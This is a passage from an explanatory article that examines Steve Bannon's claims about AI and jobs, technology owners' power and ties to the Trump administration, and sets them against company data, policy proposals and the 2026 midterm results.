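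The industry as a whole also kept talking about the threat to jobs. In late October 2026, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that experts were still questioning the gloomy talk of AI chiefs. The experts said employment had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries thought to be sensitive to AI.

### What the companies have published

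Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude. Amodei told Axios he hoped it would spur other companies to share similar data. The Stanford economists used the index to identify the occupations that AI mostly automates, and found that young people's employment had fallen in them. Anthropic supplied data that helped reveal a harm its own products may be causing, which is strong evidence against a general cover-up. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed.

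OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. The study found that around 70 percent of consumer use was unrelated to work, but left out business accounts, where any replacement of staff would be more likely to show. That month OpenAI also published a test that compares AI's output with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The test is useful for judging what AI can do but provides little evidence of how employers use it.

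All of this material is limited because usage records show what people ask the software to do, but not whether a manager later left a job unfilled. The companies also choose what to release, so outsiders can't tell whether they have held back less flattering results.

### What disclosure would settle

Bannon's demands would not fill that gap. In May 2025 he wanted a review of AI, and a year later, when he spoke to Axios about the letter to Trump, he wanted "mandatory testing and government approval". But the letter was about models that could help to design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he said Congress would be too slow and "this is going to have to be executive action". Such rules could open the laboratories to inspection, but they would not require companies to publish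 figures about jobs.

Testing the charge about jobs would take records from both AI companies and employers:

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal forecasts of job losses | AI companies | Concealment if they are worse than the public statements of the time, hype if they are milder |
| Sales material about savings on staff | AI companies | Whether customers hear a different story from the public |
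| Business use by occupation, including tasks that AI completes alone | AI companies | Where replacement is most likely |
| Hires, departures and unfilled posts by occupation and age, before and after adopting AI | Employers | Losses that never appear as layoffs |
| The tasks AI took over before a layoff, and the date it did so | Employers | AI-washing, if the software arrived later or contractors now do the work |

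AI companies' internal forecasts matter most for Bannon's accusation, because they would show what executives believed when they spoke. Companies would also be least willing to give up these records, so a court or a congressional committee would probably have to order their release.

Employers' records are a more realistic target. In November 2025 Warner and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require large companies to report to the Labor Department the layoffs they attribute to AI and the posts they leave unfilled because of it. The figures on unfilled posts would be more useful, because few of the job losses so far have come through dismissals. But the bill relies on employers to name the cause, and an employer that misleads its shareholders about why it cut jobs could give the government the same explanation. Counts of hires by age and occupation would be harder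 to misrepresent, and economists could use them to compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

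## The claim that AI moves power to technology owners

Bannon believes that a few very rich technology owners are gaining the power to decide how everyone else lives. He usually calls this "techno-feudalism", a term he was using in 2024, before he said much about AI. Better hiring records would show how many jobs AI has eliminated, but not whether he is right about this shift in power.

The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis gave the term its best-known definition in his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*. He argues that capitalism ran on profit, which a firm earns by making something and selling it in competition with other firms. He says the largest technology companies increasingly make their money from rent, which an owner collects for access to something that others can't do without. A developer who wants to sell an app to iPhone owners has usually had to use Apple's App Store, where Apple takes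 up to 30 percent of the sale. Varoufakis compares such sellers to vassals and users to serfs, because users' unpaid posts, reviews and searches make the platform more valuable.

Bannon uses "technofeudalism" more loosely than Varoufakis does. In his January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, which Raw Story excerpted, he said the oligarchs "believe in technofeudalism" and spoke of "digital serfs". That month he also accused Musk of wanting "techno-feudalism on a global scale", in an interview that Livingston quotes. Bannon is describing what the owners want, which is much harder to check than Varoufakis's account of how companies make money, since anyone can compare that with the companies' accounts. Bannon's other favourite word, "broligarchs", means technology billionaires with political power and has no economic content. He told Axios in December 2025 that America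 as a whole detested them.

One serious objection is that the technology owners are rivals. Jon Stokes, who builds AI writing tools for companies, points out in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that critics lump together Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, although several of them are feuding in public, and Thiel and Andreessen consider themselves opponents of Big Tech. The rivalry matters because a company can charge rent only if its customers have no alternative, and a business that dislikes OpenAI's prices can buy from Anthropic or Google.

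Competition between AI companies protects the employers who buy AI, but it doesn't protect their workers, because lower AI prices make workers cheaper to replace. Tyrangiel (2026), in The Atlantic's *America Isn't Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs*, gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to do the same work faster and for less, so its competitors must do the same or lose clients. Several chief executives told Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, that they felt similarly trapped, because investors expected them to replace staff and would oust the executives who refused.

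So workers can lose power to owners even if no owner has a monopoly, and Bannon's conclusion can still hold. "Feudalism" is an odd name for it, though, because a feudal lord needed his serfs to work the land.

### From lost work to lost leverage

Amodei has stated the link between jobs and power more clearly than Bannon. In remarks that Blaze Media quotes, he says that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the average person having "leverage through creating economic value". Employers need staff, and governments need wages to tax, so people with little money can win concessions by threatening to stop work. If software can do the work, that threat weakens, even before anyone is dismissed. Call-centre staff who strike for better pay are in a weak position if their employer can send the calls to an AI system the same day.

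Some unions are already trying to bargain over AI while they still can. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labour federation, told Tyrangiel that she had pushed its unions, which represent about 15 million people, to work out what they want from AI and what they would trade for it. By early 2026 only Microsoft had agreed to a deal, which gives workers a say in how it develops AI and lets them form unions without retaliation. That is little progress, but unions were weak in the technology industry long before AI.

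Amodei may underestimate the power of the vote. Retired people produce little for the market, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since a government funded by oil exports needs less from its citizens. Many such states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found its oil and remained one. So citizens' loss of economic leverage might be most dangerous in countries where elections and courts are already weak.

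Bannon doesn't appear to have argued that AI could end the country's dependence on its citizens. He came near it in 2024 when he complained that citizens get no bonus for their duties, which assumes that the country depends on them. In his interview with Stokes, he asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". His own explanation is that technology owners turn wealth into political power, which they could do even if AI destroyed no jobs.

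### Access to the White House

Bannon's evidence for that explanation is the alliance between Trump and the technology companies. He calls it crony capitalism, in which firms prosper through political connections. In January 2025 he was more relaxed about it, telling Inskeep that the billionaires at Trump's side were trophies, men Trump had broken. By September, after Trump hosted Zuckerberg and Bill Gates for dinner, Bannon was saying in a clip reproduced by Raw Story that the joining of corporate and government power "is what is destroying this country".

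According to Axios, the administration awarded the companies huge contracts, partly shielded them from some tariffs and helped broker their deals in the Middle East. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Trump answered his texts at any hour. A New York Times investigation, which Tyrangiel cites, found that Sacks had at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI while he was shaping government AI policy. In May 2026, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an executive order on AI. This last case is the strongest support for Bannon because the owners changed a decision, whereas dinners and text messages show only that they had access.

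The White House has reasons to favour AI companies apart from their influence. It says that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI, and that heavy regulation would make the country lose. It also counts on AI for economic growth and new jobs. According to Axios, the AI boom was the strong part of an otherwise stagnant economy in late 2025. Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

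The argument about China is also a reply to Bannon's claim about power. If somebody is going to control very capable AI, Americans may prefer companies that answer to American courts over the Chinese Communist Party. That is a good reason to want American companies to stay ahead, but a weaker reason to stop states from regulating how employers use AI, since such rules needn't slow research.

Bannon avoids blaming Trump for any of this. He told Tyrangiel that the president was getting "selective information" from Musk, Sacks and others who had used him.

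### Would Bannon's remedies save a job?

Most of Bannon's remedies would still let employers replace staff with software. Breaking up the largest technology firms, for example, would reduce each owner's political influence. But the smaller companies would sell much the same products, probably at lower prices, which could make replacing staff more attractive.

The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Bannon signed alongside the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, eminent academics and former Obama officials. The ban would not affect models that already write code and answer customers' questions, and an employer could replace a paralegal with AI far less capable than superintelligence. The ban could later protect experienced staff and manual workers, but only if replacing them takes AI that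 is better than people at nearly everything.

The Humans First letter of May 2026, from more than 60 of Trump's allies, compared the most powerful models to nuclear systems and aircraft. It demanded testing and government approval to address catastrophic risks, but a model that passed could still do the work of every junior accountant in the country. Approval might even strengthen the owners whom Bannon dislikes. Stokes argues that the biggest AI companies already warn about dangerous models to win rules that favour them, and a large company can afford an approval process that would bankrupt a small one. Still, a government that ran the process and could refuse a release would place a real limit on the owners' power. According to Axios, even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

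Bannon also opposes pre-emption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Congress had rejected it twice by December 2025, and the administration then turned to executive action. Defeating pre-emption doesn't save jobs by itself, but it leaves states free to try to protect them. States were considering more than 1,000 AI bills in early 2026, and Shuler expected unions to have more success in the states than in Congress.

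Bannon's remedy with the most direct effect on jobs came from the left. He backs a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. AI needs computing power, so a ban would limit how much of it employers could buy and keep the price up. It would also reduce construction jobs, and companies could build abroad. By September 2026 the bill had no co-sponsors in the Senate and 14 supporters in the House, all Democrats, so it was far from becoming law.

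### Who should own the gains

Bannon told Tyrangiel that the government should take a stake in AI companies that matches the scale of its support for them. He suggested "50 percent as a starter." His model was the 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that the government took in August 2025. He also wanted the government to put people with good judgment on the companies' boards.

This would take much power from the present owners, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint about joining corporate power to government power. A government that owns half of an AI company earns more when the company sells more software, including software that replaces people. It could tell the company to hold that software back, at a cost to the Treasury, but whether it did would depend on who was president.

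Within months, both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had supported the idea. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* covers Sanders's proposal for a public stake in the largest AI companies. Trump told reporters in June 2026 that a partnership with these companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to profit rather than populism.

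A stake helps people who lose their jobs only if the money from it reaches them, and Bannon talked to Tyrangiel about board seats rather than payments to households. A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be the simplest way to pass that money on. Bannon has said he prefers ownership, and in 2024 he wanted citizens to hold a share of the economy's assets. He has also called for higher taxes on the wealthy, but neither position commits him to a basic income.

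Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) describes plans that some technology owners have offered. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos proposed that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no federal income tax. That would not help people who lose their wages and have no other income, since they would owe no income tax anyway. Altman, who long supported a basic income, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of cash. People could use it to pay rent only by selling what they made with it. Neither plan would change who owns AI companies.

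Sanders has gone further than Bannon on work. In October 2025 he proposed profit sharing, a tax on large corporations that use robots, and a shorter working week. A shorter week can save jobs. If AI lets a firm do the same work in 10 percent fewer hours, cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 keeps everyone employed. To keep weekly pay the same, the firm has to raise hourly pay by about 11 percent (40/36 = 1.11). Its wage bill doesn't change, so workers get the gain as free time and shareholders get none of it. Shareholders would resist, and a firm with foreign competitors might lose business.

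### Sanders, Bannon and China

Bannon and Sanders shared a stage on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organised by the Future of Life Institute, and made much the same complaint. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want guardrails. But Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's policy proposals as "far apart", and the gap is widest on China.

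Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology immediately, and then turn to regulation at home. Either plan could answer the White House's warning that America would lose the race if it slowed down. A treaty would slow both countries together, but it works only if each can check that the other is complying. Bannon's quarantine would put China so far behind that America could slow down without losing its lead, provided that China couldn't smuggle the chips or learn to make them. Huang, who has a financial interest in selling chips, says export restrictions haven't slowed Chinese AI.

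It would be hard to both quarantine China and sign a treaty with it. China has little reason to agree to a pause with a country that is cutting off its supplies, unless the pressure persuades it to negotiate. The treaty would do more for American workers, because a pause would limit how much more of their work AI can do. A quarantine would leave American companies free to develop AI as fast as they can until Bannon got the domestic rules he wants, and stopping China from buying American software doesn't help an office worker who loses a job to it.

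### The 2026 midterms and the 2028 election

Bannon told Axios in December 2025 that the alliance with Big Tech was a trap for Trump, because it would cost him his most committed supporters. In June 2026 he predicted on War Room that Republicans would lose the Senate and blamed them for abandoning working-class voters who felt "crushed", according to Raw Story's *Steve Bannon is not betting on the GOP in November's midterms* (2026).

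He was right about the result. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. One such network, Leading the Future, had launched with about $100 million in backing. In South Carolina, the Republican senator took $4.5 million in AI money and lost to a challenger whose advertisements attacked her over data centres. Industry money evidently doesn't guarantee a seat, which is some comfort to anyone who shares Bannon's fear of technology owners' power.

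The result alone is weak evidence of why voters turned against Republicans, since the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. The evidence on data centres is stronger. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

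Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI adoption among the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day. This count alone does not show that voters rejected them over AI. If most Republicans in competitive seats supported rapid adoption, most of the losers would have supported it too, whatever the voters' reasons.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal surveyed voters after the election, said AI came last among the reasons for their choice, at 1 percent. Yet a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a voter may care about data centres but still choose a candidate because of the cost of living. Cygnal's respondents also said Democrats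 should crack down on AI companies and data centres, as well as health insurers and drug companies.

Besides jobs, voters were angry about electricity bills, water use and the buildings themselves, which people in Buchanan's focus groups called "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were starting. He said at a Newsweek webinar after the election that voters more generally felt the world was "less and less in their control". That feeling is closer to Bannon's question about who runs the deal than to his forecasts of unemployment.

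The evidence is weaker for his prediction that the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" when the midterm fight turned ugly. Leading the Future's affiliates backed candidates from both parties, but the network had planned to work across party lines from the start, so backing both was not a desertion.

Bannon also told Axios in May 2025 that the loss of jobs to AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Cohen (2026) reported in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that possible Democratic candidates were taking up the fight over data centres by October 2026. One of them, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to restrict some projects after promoting the industry. Jobs could still overtake data centres as an issue by 2028, but with unemployment at 4.0 percent, it is easier to campaign against visible data centres than against a lack of hiring.
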